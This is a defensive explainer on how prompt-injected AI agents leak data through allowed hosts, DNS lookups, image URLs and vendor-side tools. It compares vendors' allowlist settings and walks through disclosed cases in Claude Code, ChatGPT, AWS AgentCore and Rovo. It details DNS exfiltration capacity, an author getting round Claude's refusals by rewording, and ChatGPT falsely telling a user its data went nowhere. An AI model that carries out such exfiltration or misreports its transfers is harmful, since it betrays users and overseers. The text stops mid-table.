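# Data exfiltration by AI agents through channels that network allowlists permit

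## What a network allowlist checks, and how an agent can be made to leak data

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, runs code or opens web pages on a user's behalf. A coding agent, for example, reads a repository, edits files, installs packages and runs tests. Some of this work requires a network connection, and the connection used to download a package can also send data out. Exfiltration is the movement of data to a place where someone not entitled to it can read it. Egress is any network traffic that leaves the environment in which the agent or its code runs. To limit egress, administrators commonly use a domain allowlist, which is a list of host names that the agent's code may contact. A filter blocks connections to all other hosts. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from a firm that researches attacks on such systems, describes the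 allowlist as the primary defence against an agent being tricked into sending data out over the web. Data has nevertheless leaked through name lookups, the addresses of images that a chat window loads, and permitted services on which the attacker also has an account.

### Prompt injection

This trick is called prompt injection. An attacker plants text in material the model reads, and the text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term, basing it on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

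In a direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction, while in an indirect one, an attacker with no access to the system puts it in text that the system will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him. The victim of an indirect injection is the user, as *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) points out. For coding agents, the hostile text may be in a bug report. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes a user who asks the agent to fix a reported bug. The report contains an instruction to run a script that sends the latest commit message to a stranger's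 server.

The model complies because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the bug report reach it in one stream. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), an agent turns sources of very different trustworthiness into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model works on), and the same layers of the network process all of them, with no hard boundary between instruction and data. Databases can enforce such a boundary through parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine cannot mistake the text for a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, and that a complete fix like the one for SQL injection may therefore never arrive.

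Some defences reduce prompt injection without eliminating it. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues marked the untrusted part of the input so that the model could recognise it as data. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-family models from above 50% to below 2%, a large gain, though the team ran the experiments itself, on models of early 2024. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a security boundary. Willison is harsher about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He calls that a failing grade in web security, because attackers can keep rephrasing an attack until they find a version that works.

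OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, using plausible business emails instead of blunt commands, and that classifiers placed in front of the agent do not usually catch them. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. As a vendor, OpenAI has little to gain from admitting this, and outside critics agree.

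*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success, since a model may read the planted text and still carry on with the user's task. But a defender cannot count on that. David C describes the model as an inherently confusable deputy. A "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. He advises relying mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, whatever the model decides. A network allowlist is one such safeguard.

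### Three conditions for theft

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data. An agent that lacks any one of these may still misbehave, but it cannot leak the user's private data to an attacker. OpenAI uses a similar scheme from conventional security engineering, in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party).

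Most agents would be useless without the first condition, access to private data, though an operator can limit that access. Before the agent starts work, the cloud version of Codex deletes any secrets the customer has configured, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, but the agent can still read the customer's code. The second condition, exposure to hostile text, is even harder to remove because such text can arrive in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts or any web page. Willison (2026), in his running list of exfiltration attacks, considers the third condition, outward communication, generally the easiest of the three to cut off. Operators use an allowlist to try to cut it off while leaving the agent enough network access to do its job.

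Suppose a company gives a coding agent a repository to maintain. The agent can read an access key of 40 lower-case hexadecimal characters and a customer file of 1,000,000 bytes. It also reads bug reports, which anyone can file. Its code runs in a sandbox, in this case a container that limits what the code can read and connect to. All web traffic from the sandbox must pass through an egress proxy, a server that applies the company's rules to outbound requests. The allowlist has four entries: a code host, two package registries, and the model vendor's API, where programs send requests to the model.

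Everything on that list is ordinary. OpenAI's preset list for Codex cloud tasks includes GitHub and the main JavaScript and Python package registries, along with several dozen other domains. Willison noted in January 2026 that the default list for Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent included Anthropic's own API.

The first two of Willison's conditions clearly hold here, and the company is relying on the allowlist to remove the third. A channel too small for the customer file may still be large enough for the key. The key is 40 bytes of text and fits easily into one web address. The file is 25,000 times as long, so a thief would need either an upload or a great many small requests to take it.

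### One outbound request, stage by stage

When the agent downloads a package from one of the two registries, the request goes through eight stages, and a plain domain allowlist checks one of them.

| Stage | What happens | Does a domain allowlist inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call approval | The program around the model decides whether the command may run | No |
| Name lookup | A DNS server turns the registry's host name into a numeric address | No |
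| Connection | The proxy connects to that address | No |
| Host name | The proxy compares the requested name with the list | Yes |
| Path | The request specifies one package among all those on the host | No |
| Method | GET asks for a file; POST or PUT would normally send one | No |
| Credential | A token, where the request has one, tells the registry whose account is acting | No |
| Content | The body of the request, empty for a simple download | No |

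Approval comes first, before a command runs. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that these decisions are based on the command's text and, in one mode, on a second model's judgement. Neither can account for everything the command will do once it starts, so Anthropic adds a sandbox that the operating system enforces on the running process. Claude Code also has a mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically, on the reasoning that the sandbox contains them. An operator who chooses this mode relies more on the network rules.

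The next three stages do not always follow the order of the table. Claude Code's proxy checks the host name against the list before looking up the address. In a sandbox that makes its own lookups, the queries leave before any web proxy has seen a request, and they can carry data. Some products also check the address after the lookup. Anthropic's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses, and OpenAI's refuses names that resolve to any non-public address or fail to resolve. OpenAI describes its check as best-effort, because the address of a hostile name can change between the check and the connection. Both checks protect internal machines, but neither establishes who controls a public address.

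Products also differ in how they compare the requested host with the list. In Codex's local proxy, an exact entry matches only that host. In GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent, an entry for a domain also admits every subdomain. An administrator who copies a list from Codex to Copilot may therefore allow more hosts than she intended.

A request's path, method, credential and content normally travel inside a connection encrypted with a protocol called TLS. A proxy can read them only if it terminates TLS, meaning it decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again. Anthropic's proxy does not do this by default. It allows or blocks connections based on the host name that the program in the sandbox supplies, and the company warns that code might exploit this to reach a host outside the allowlist. An experimental setting makes the proxy decrypt traffic to insert credentials, but adds no content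 filtering. Docker gives the same warning about the network filter in its own agent sandboxes, which restricts domains without inspecting the traffic.

A few products check more than the host name. GitHub accepts entries that allow only one path on a host and everything under it. OpenAI lets customers of Codex's cloud version restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, three methods that ordinarily retrieve information. The Codex restriction would block an ordinary upload of the invented company's customer file. It would protect the key much less, because a GET request includes an address, which can contain the key. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the whole address a visitor requests, and that websites commonly log it.

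The allowlist restricts which hosts the agent may contact, but not whose account on a host receives the data or what the request carries. For example, the company's sandbox might send two requests to the model vendor's API. One uses the company's credential and sends the model a question. The other uses a credential that an attacker placed in a bug report, and stores the customer file in the attacker's account. A domain allowlist permits both because the host name is the same. PromptArmor advises administrators to check, for each candidate host, whether an attacker could supply the credentials for a write or own a location on the host where the agent could submit content. All four hosts on the company's list let unrelated customers hold accounts, so the company has to check each of them.

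An allowlist can still stop some leaks. In OpenAI's bug-report example, the script sends the commit message to a host that no sensible list would include, so a filter would block it. PromptArmor judges that exfiltration is likely to fail when an agent cannot reach a domain the attacker controls. But Anthropic states in its documentation that any approach that allows network egress can still leak data the agent can read, and its sandbox manual gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to create a path out. The documentation is a better guide on this point than *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's post introducing Claude Code's sandbox, which claims that sandboxing leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated".

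### Three requesters

The stages above assume that the request starts in the sandbox. Often it starts elsewhere and does not pass through the sandbox's proxy. The requester is the component that sends the request, and for most agents it can be the sandbox, the user's browser or app, or the vendor's server.

The user's browser can send data out when it displays the agent's answer. Chat windows commonly accept Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and a Markdown image tells the browser to load a picture from a given address. Willison describes a common attack in which the attacker gets the model to write an image whose address contains the private data, and the browser sends the data when it fetches the picture. The web page's Content Security Policy limits which hosts the browser may load images from, and this list is separate from the sandbox's allowlist. Messaging apps can also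 leak data through ordinary links. PromptArmor found that in apps such as Slack and Telegram a link preview makes the same type of request as a click, so data can leave as soon as the agent replies.

A program on the user's own machine can do the same thing. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox and that the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit it.

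When a vendor offers web access as a service, the vendor's server makes the requests. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's manual for that feature of its API, warns of exfiltration whenever the model handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. The tool has its own domain list, and the model may not compose the addresses it fetches. Codex's web search also has its own setting, separate from network access for commands. According to OpenAI, the search by default returns results from an index the company maintains instead of fetching live pages.

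Suppose a planted bug report leads the invented company's agent to put the 40-character key into the address of an image in its reply. The developer's browser sends the key out when it loads the image. The sandbox sends nothing, so the proxy, with its four permitted hosts, has no request to refuse or log. Checking the agent's answers can't replace monitoring the network, though. *Silent Egress* (2026), which measured leaks by observing network traffic, showed that an agent can send sensitive information out through tool calls while a check of its text output finds nothing wrong.

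## Listing every component that can send a request

A defender's first task is to list every requester and, next to each one, the rule that governs it.

A single product can need several entries. Anthropic's *Corporate networks*, a guide for administrators of its Claude Science app, distinguishes three kinds of outbound connection. The app's own connections, for signing in and calling the model, go through the customer's corporate proxy. When Claude runs code, the app's allowlist filters the traffic, except that on Windows, downloads by the conda package manager run outside the sandbox. Interactive previews load display libraries from public content networks, and in a browser tab only the customer's ordinary web policy applies to them. Tightening the app's allowlist would not affect the previews or the sign-in traffic.

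### Where each vendor puts the setting

Vendors give control of the allowlist to different people. For the sandbox in which Claude's chat product runs code, the owners of a Team or Enterprise organisation choose the allowlist, according to Anthropic's manual, *Create and edit files with Claude*. For Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's machines, the person who creates the environment chooses it. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* explains that each environment has its own allowlist and that administrators cannot push one allowlist to every member's environments. An owner can publish a shared environment with a standard allowlist, but members see it in a menu next to their personal environments.

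GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced a settings page for each repository, where administrators could add allowed hosts, drop GitHub's recommended list or disable the firewall. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced controls that cover all of an organisation's repositories and can stop repository administrators from adding entries. By default, each repository's own settings still apply. GitHub describes the firewall's limits in a separate manual, *Customize the firewall*.

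The table compares six products. In the last column, an MCP server is a program that connects an agent to outside tools or data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and a hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point in a session.

| Product | Where to set the list | Default | Limits on methods | Outside the setting, by the vendor's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chat | Organisation settings, under Capabilities | Package managers on individual plans; no network for new Enterprise organisations | None documented | Anthropic: MCP integrations |
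| Claude Code, local | Settings files, which administrators can lock | Sandbox off; once on, the list starts empty | None in the built-in proxy | Anthropic: built-in file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks |
| Claude Code, cloud | Each environment's network settings | "Limited", with package managers allowed | None documented | Anthropic: GitHub traffic, MCP connectors, most hosts for which the environment stores a key |
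| Codex, local | Configuration file | Network off | Optional: GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only | OpenAI: web search, which has its own setting |
| Codex, cloud | Each environment's internet settings | Network off while the agent works | Optional: GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only | OpenAI: setup scripts, which have full internet access |
| Copilot coding agent | Repository or organisation settings | GitHub's recommended list | None documented | GitHub: MCP servers, setup steps, anything outside its GitHub Actions environment |

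The table has no row for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. PromptArmor mentions Cursor in its allowlist guide but gives no settings, so an administrator who uses it has to fill in the same columns from the vendor's current manual.

Local Claude Code needs the most preparation. Someone has to turn the sandbox on, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. A setting makes it exit instead. With the sandbox on, a command that needs a new host normally prompts the user for approval. If the user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code also saves the host as a rule for the separate web-fetching tool, so both commands and that tool can reach it. Administrators can have requests for new hosts refused automatically instead of prompting the user.

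Refusing a request is safer than asking the user to approve it, because users rarely say no. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts before the sandbox existed. An approval prompt also offers little protection when the user has already been fooled. In an exercise the article describes, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them out, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

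Codex on a developer's machine has two network settings, both off by default. The first gives commands network access, which is unrestricted unless the developer also turns on the second, a proxy. With both on, commands cannot reach any outside host until someone allows it. The proxy also has a "limited" mode for read-only work. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), this mode disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy cannot distinguish reads from writes inside an encrypted tunnel.

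In Codex's cloud version, the riskiest period may come before the agent starts. The setup script has full internet access and runs before Codex deletes the customer's secrets, so a hostile install script in a dependency could read the secrets and send them out over the internet.

Defaults can also be unclear. Anthropic describes network access on Team plans as off by default in one passage of its chat manual and as on for package managers in another. The administrator therefore has to check the actual setting.

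### What "package managers only" permits

Anthropic describes this option in Claude chat as access to approved package managers, such as npm, PyPI and GitHub. npm and PyPI are the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. GitHub also hosts packages, but it is mainly a site where anyone can open an account and store code.

*Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, examines the domains behind the label. The first entry in the short list is api.anthropic.com, the address at which programs call Claude. The post demonstrates how to use that entry to copy a user's data into another Anthropic account, and warns that other entries might permit similar attacks. The label describes what the list is for, but a defender also needs to know what each host accepts.

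Claude Code's cloud version has a checkbox called "Allow package managers", and the list behind it is much longer. In Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, an earlier version of the manual from when the setting was called "Trusted", the default list has about 200 entries. Besides package registries, it covers:

- code hosts, including the GitHub address for posting short snippets;
- container registries and Linux distributions;
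- cloud platforms, with wildcard entries for Amazon's and Google's services;
- monitoring services such as Sentry and Datadog, which receive logs and error reports from their customers' programs.

Anthropic says that environments saved under the old name still reach the same hosts but now open as "Limited" with the package-manager box ticked. PromptArmor warns against the Amazon wildcard, which admits every name under amazonaws.com, because any Amazon cloud customer, including an attacker, can register a name there. Claude Code also uses a separate list from Claude chat, so a team that approved "package managers" for chat has not reviewed the Claude Code list. An inventory should therefore record the entries themselves and the date someone copied them.

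### Requests that bypass the list

Storing an API key can give an agent access to more hosts. Claude Code's cloud version lets a user save a key as a "network secret", which a proxy outside the virtual machine attaches to requests for the hosts the user names. This keeps the key out of the agent's reach, but it also lets sessions contact those hosts even if the environment's network level would otherwise block them, apart from a few excluded hosts such as Anthropic's API and the main package registries. Someone who reviews only the allowed domains will miss these hosts.

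The list also needs separate entries for the tools that search the web and open pages. Where these tools run affects what they can reach. Patrick McCanna's *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* points out that Claude Code's page-fetching tool runs on the user's own machine, so it can reach internal company sites that Anthropic's servers could not. Changing one component's permissions can also change how another behaves. If a Codex user gives commands full access, web search switches by default from OpenAI's stored index to live results.

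A control may not cover every tool that its name suggests. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes such a case in Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including the Jira ticket tracker and the Confluence document store. Rovo has one tool for searching the web and another for opening the results. An administrator can disable web search for the whole organisation, but PromptArmor found that the tool for opening results remained available.

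In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploaded a file containing a hidden prompt injection and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo read the tickets and related documents, added their contents to a URL on the attacker's site and opened it. The site's log then contained the data. Nobody had to approve the request, and nothing in the tool prevented Rovo from opening a URL it had composed itself. When the user reopened the chat, it showed only the suggested ticket updates.

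PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number but sent nothing more for over two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. The account comes from one firm that sells security services, though its screenshots show both the disabled setting and the attacker's log. An administrator who had written "web search: off" in an inventory would have recorded the setting correctly but missed a route that was still open. The inventory needs a line for each tool and a test of whether the setting removes that tool.

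Most of the lists in the table don't cover MCP servers. A local MCP server runs as a separate process with the user's full access. A remote connector in a Claude Code cloud session works even if its domain isn't on the allowed list, because its traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. Copilot's agent comes with some MCP servers already configured, including one for GitHub, according to Microsoft's *Customizing, extending, and validating the Copilot coding agent*. GitHub's firewall adds a warning to the pull request when it blocks the agent, but it doesn't cover these servers, so they can send data without triggering a warning. For Claude chat, Anthropic claims that disabling network access "eliminates this risk entirely", but the same page notes that MCP integrations can still communicate, so it is safer to assume that some risk remains.

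Local MCP servers are easier to contain than remote ones. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program, which puts file tools, hooks and local MCP servers behind the same boundary as shell commands. But Claude Code has to reach the model, so the boundary's allowlist must include Anthropic's API, and shell commands can then reach it too. If the built-in command sandbox also runs inside the container, a combination Anthropic describes, shell commands can have their own shorter allowlist. Neither layer affects a connector that runs on the vendor's servers, so the user has to turn it off.

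InfoQ reports that a flaw in Claude Code let a repository's settings file define a hook that ran at startup, before the user had accepted the prompt asking whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads the project's settings.

Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Users can exempt commands that do not work inside it, and Claude may ask to rerun a failed command outside it. If the user already has a rule approving all uses of a download tool, that rule also covers the rerun, which then happens without a prompt or a network filter. Anthropic provides a setting that forbids these reruns, but the inventory must still list exempted commands separately.

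The last group consists of programs on the user's screen. Rovo's chat window, for instance, loads images from addresses in the agent's answers. When Claude Code controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, where permission prompts for each application replace the sandbox. A browser extension that lets an agent click and type also works outside the sandbox, because the browser sends the requests over its own connection.

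### The inventory for the example company

Suppose the company's developers use the agent through a web chat window. The agent program and its commands run in the container, behind the proxy, which permits four hosts. A build server with open internet access installs the project's dependencies before each session. An MCP server on the developer's machine fetches bug reports, and the vendor's search and page-fetching tools are enabled.

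| Requester | Where it runs | Rule that governs it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and hooks | Container | Egress proxy, four hosts | An attacker can hold an account on any of the four |
| Name lookups | Container | None | A lookup can carry the key |
| Agent program calling the model | Container | Egress proxy, through the entry for the vendor's API | The vendor receives whatever the agent reads |
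| Dependency installation | Build server | None | An install script can send out anything stored there |
| Bug-report MCP server | Developer's machine | The developer's own permissions | It can contact any host the developer can |
| Search and page fetching | Vendor's server | Vendor's tool settings | A search query or page address can carry the key |
| Display of the answer | Developer's browser | The chat page's Content Security Policy | An image address can carry the key |

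The company can close some of these routes without building anything. It can turn off search and page fetching, which this agent doesn't need to fix bugs, and keep the key and the customer file off the build server. It can also move the MCP server into the container, but it would then have to add the bug tracker's host to the allowlist as a fifth entry, unless the code host already serves the reports.

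The "where it runs" column needs checking after product updates. Anthropic's Cowork agent originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. InfoQ reports that Anthropic later moved the agent's control program onto the user's computer to improve reliability, leaving only code execution in the virtual machine.

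## Restricting DNS lookups

The example company's inventory lists no rule for DNS lookups. The egress proxy filters the container's web requests, but the container looks up host names itself and can look up any name. A lookup alone can carry data out, so blocking the connection that would normally follow is not enough.

### How a lookup reaches an attacker

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into numeric addresses. No single server stores every name, so whoever registers a domain designates servers, called authoritative servers, to answer queries about it. An attacker can register a cheap domain and run its authoritative server.

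Programs rarely contact authoritative servers directly. Mockapetris (1987), in *Domain Names*, the specification on which later DNS standards build, describes an arrangement in which a small "stub resolver" on each machine passes queries to a shared recursive server, which does the searching. If code in the company's container looks up a name under the attacker's domain, the query travels as follows:

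1. The code requests the address of a host name that ends in the attacker's domain. The beginning of the name is the stolen data.
2. The container's stub resolver passes the whole name to a recursive server, which the company or its cloud provider runs outside the container.
3. The recursive server looks in its cache. Nobody has requested this name before, so the cache holds no answer.
4. The recursive server queries servers higher in the naming hierarchy, and their replies refer it to the attacker's server.
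5. The recursive server sends the query to the attacker's server, which logs the name.

The recursive server, which needs internet access to resolve names, delivers the data, so the container never contacts the attacker directly. Even if a firewall blocks every connection from the container to the internet, this route stays open as long as the container can reach the recursive server. The attacker's server can reply with any address or an error, since the data has already arrived.

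An attacker who controls the replies can also send instructions back in them, and a program in the container can keep looking up names to collect more. This two-way use of lookups is called DNS tunnelling, and it can give an outsider a working command line inside a container that has no internet connection.

### How much fits in one lookup

Mockapetris limits a label, the part of a name between two dots, to 63 bytes and a whole name to 255. Microsoft's *What is the real maximum length of a DNS name?* explains why the second limit allows at most 253 readable characters. In transmission, a length byte precedes each label and a zero byte ends the name. The dots are not sent, so the transmitted name is two bytes longer than the readable one.

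The company's key has 40 characters, so it fits in a single label, which can hold 63. DNS treats upper and lower case as identical, which could garble a mixed-case secret unless the thief encoded it first. A lower-case hexadecimal key needs no encoding because it contains only digits and the letters a to f, all of which host names allow.

The customer file takes more work. It may contain any byte, while host names conventionally contain only letters, digits and hyphens. In hexadecimal, each byte of the file becomes two characters. Suppose the attacker's domain, the dots and a serial number for reassembling the pieces use 33 of the 253 characters:

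- 253 − 33 = 220 characters left for data
- 220 ÷ 2 = 110 bytes in each lookup
- 1,000,000 ÷ 110 ≈ 9,100 lookups for the whole file

A denser 32-symbol encoding would fit about 137 bytes into the same space and reduce the total to roughly 7,300 lookups. Compressing the file first would reduce it further. At one lookup a second, 9,100 lookups take about two and a half hours, and at ten a second about 15 minutes. Caching doesn't slow the transfer, because each piece of the file produces a new name.

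DNS is therefore a poor way to move large files but an adequate way to steal passwords, access keys and short passages of text.

### An approval list that included lookup tools

Three disclosed cases show how products left DNS lookups unrestricted. In Claude Code, the flaw was in the approval step, before any network rule could apply.

In the spring of 2025, Claude Code could read files in the user's project without asking permission. It asked before running shell commands, except those on a built-in list of commands considered safe. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how its author noticed that a harmless command ran without a prompt and found the list in the program's source code. He then had Claude review the list for commands that an attacker could misuse, and it picked out four network diagnostic tools. Each tool looks up whatever host name it receives, and that name can contain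 a secret.

In the demonstration, text planted in a source file led Claude Code to read an API key from the project's configuration and run one of the four tools with the key in the host name, without giving the developer a chance to refuse. Claude had declined the author's first attempts, which asked for the key directly, and had declined to contact domains that security testers commonly use. The author got past these refusals with less direct wording and an ordinary domain. A real attacker would have had no reason to choose a well-known testing domain.

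The author reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed taking the four tools off the list, so that Claude Code would ask the user before running them. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity (7.1 out of 10) and reported it fixed on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, attributes the problem to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". NIST adds that an attacker needed a way to get untrusted content into the model's context, a condition that is easy to meet in a coding agent. Claude Code updates itself by default, and Anthropic has since forced versions older than 1.0.24 to update.

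An approval prompt is a weak defence against this type of leak because users rarely refuse one. Diagnostic tools look up names, but so does a package manager or test script every time it contacts a host. A permission list that sorts commands into safe and unsafe would have to account for every program that does this.

### A runtime that blocked connections only

ChatGPT can run Python code in a container to analyse files that the user uploads. OpenAI said the container could not make direct outbound requests. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), by Check Point Research, a security company's research group, reports that attempts to connect to outside hosts failed. DNS lookups still worked, and the researchers used them to send data to their own server.

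ChatGPT also has an approval step for outgoing data. Developers can publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, that can call outside services. Before such a call, the user sees the destination and the data and can refuse. The DNS channel produced no such prompt. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed that the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent. The approval step thus depended on the container's network restrictions, and the DNS lookups bypassed both.

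The attack could start with a prompt that the victim copied from a website offering productivity tips, or with a GPT whose instructions contained the attack. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of lab results and described some symptoms. The GPT gave its assessment, which the researchers' server also received, along with the patient's name. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not.

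This demonstration suggests that an attacker may need far fewer than 9,100 lookups. The researchers didn't need the whole PDF, because the model had already condensed it to the part worth stealing. In the same way, an attacker could have the example company's agent pick out the ten most valuable customers. If each record takes 100 bytes, ten lookups would carry them all.

The researchers also used the channel to run commands in the container. These commands bypassed the model's safety checks, and the results went directly to the researchers' server without appearing in the chat.

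OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point Research's post, published on 30 March, doesn't explain how the fix works, so defenders can't copy it.

### AWS's sandbox mode

In the longest of the three cases, Amazon Web Services (AWS) argued for months that DNS lookups should stay open. AWS sells Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for building agents. One of these services, the Code Interpreter, runs code that a model writes. Customers choose among three network modes. Public mode gives the code open internet access. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer configures. AWS originally advertised the third, sandbox mode, as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

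BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a test of this claim. Researchers at the security firm had the interpreter request a web page from a server that logs DNS lookups. The connection failed, but the server received the lookup. They then built a two-way channel over DNS, activated it through instructions hidden in a spreadsheet file, and used it to read files from S3, Amazon's storage service.

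How much an attacker could take depended on the interpreter's permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket (a customer's named storage area) in the account and every secret in the account's secrets store. Code that analyses a spreadsheet doesn't need access to either. Sonrai Security, a cloud-security firm, had warned in an earlier article, *Sandboxed to Compromised*, that sandbox mode did not sufficiently protect the credentials attached to the interpreter.

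AWS's response changed several times:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw; AWS reproduces it three days later |
| 20 October 2025 | BeyondTrust submits the two-way demonstration that AWS had requested |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and is working on a more robust one |
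| 23 December 2025 | AWS declines to fix the behaviour and says it will change the documentation |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the channel |

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the same flaw as BeyondTrust on the day AWS announced the rollback. Its researchers noticed that the interpreter held an address for uploading logs to S3. The interpreter had to resolve S3's host names to use that address, so they tested whether it would resolve others. It resolved google.com, although the sandbox blocked direct traffic to the resulting address. The researchers then placed a test string in a lookup, and the string reached a name server they controlled.

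AWS defended the behaviour in a statement that BeyondTrust reprints, saying its services were "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode was meant to provide access only to S3, that S3 operations needed DNS resolution, and that customers who wanted complete isolation could use VPC mode. AWS also changed its description of sandbox mode to "limited external network access". It had nevertheless given the reported flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card.

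The S3 argument justifies resolving only the names of S3's servers, and AWS's fix later showed that S3 could work without resolving every other name on the internet. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reported that after the April change, S3 names still resolved inside the sandbox but Google's did not. The practical difficulty of the change may have been a better argument for AWS. The November rollback suggests that the first fix caused problems, but AWS did not say where.

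Mariusz Gebala, a cloud engineer, tested sandbox mode on 26 April and confirmed the change. Gebala (2026) reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that outside names no longer resolved. Names for S3 and three other AWS services still resolved, but only S3 accepted a connection. Sonrai Security's account differs slightly, reporting that only S3 names resolved, but the difference matters little here because lookups for AWS's own service names go to Amazon's name servers. Gebala also suggests that Unit 42 may have been describing public mode. This is unlikely, since public mode would not have blocked direct traffic, and AWS acknowledged that sandbox mode resolved names.

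Administrators who look this case up may find outdated advice. The Q&A in BeyondTrust's post still says AWS won't issue a patch, although a note at the top reports the fix. AWS's manual page on network modes, *Resource management*, now mentions S3 access under sandbox mode and no longer mentions DNS.

Sonrai Security found that, even with DNS closed, code in sandbox mode could read from and write to S3 buckets belonging to unrelated customers, and used S3 to rebuild BeyondTrust's two-way channel. AWS provides S3 access deliberately and can't know which buckets a customer needs. DNS rules can't solve this problem, which affects any permitted service where an attacker can have an account.

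### Private networks that still resolve outside names

While the DNS channel was still open, the common advice was to switch to VPC mode. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told administrators to move critical workloads there immediately. AWS's automated compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, is consistent with this advice because it fails any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode.

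An administrator could follow this advice and pass the check, and data could still leak through DNS. Gebala set up an interpreter in a private network with no route to the internet. Connections to outside hosts timed out, as he expected, but google.com still resolved. By default, machines in such a network send their lookups to a resolver run by Amazon, which resolves any host name even if the network has no internet connection.

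Gebala then added Amazon's DNS firewall, which filters lookups as they pass through that resolver. He allowed names under amazonaws.com and blocked all others. When he repeated the test, the outside name no longer resolved and the AWS names still did. He didn't run his own name server to confirm that stolen data would have arrived before the change, so his result shows only that the route was open. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had confirmed that data arrived in their tests of sandbox mode.

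AWS had recommended the firewall to Unit 42, and its public statement mentioned control over DNS as an advantage of VPC mode. Others left out this detail when they repeated the advice. Customers who choose VPC mode have to restrict DNS lookups themselves.

Infosecurity Magazine also quoted Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, who concluded from the case that perimeter controls are "architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code. Gebala's comparison supports a more modest conclusion about DNS, because the perimeter lacked a rule for lookups and adding one closed the channel. Varadarajan's argument is stronger for the S3 channel, where the traffic goes to a service the perimeter is supposed to allow.

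### Comparing the remedies

The table applies six remedies to the example company. It assumes that an attacker's code already runs in the container and can read both the key and the file.

| Remedy | The 40-character key | The 1,000,000-byte file |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt for lookup tools | Leaves if the user approves or another program makes the lookup | The same |
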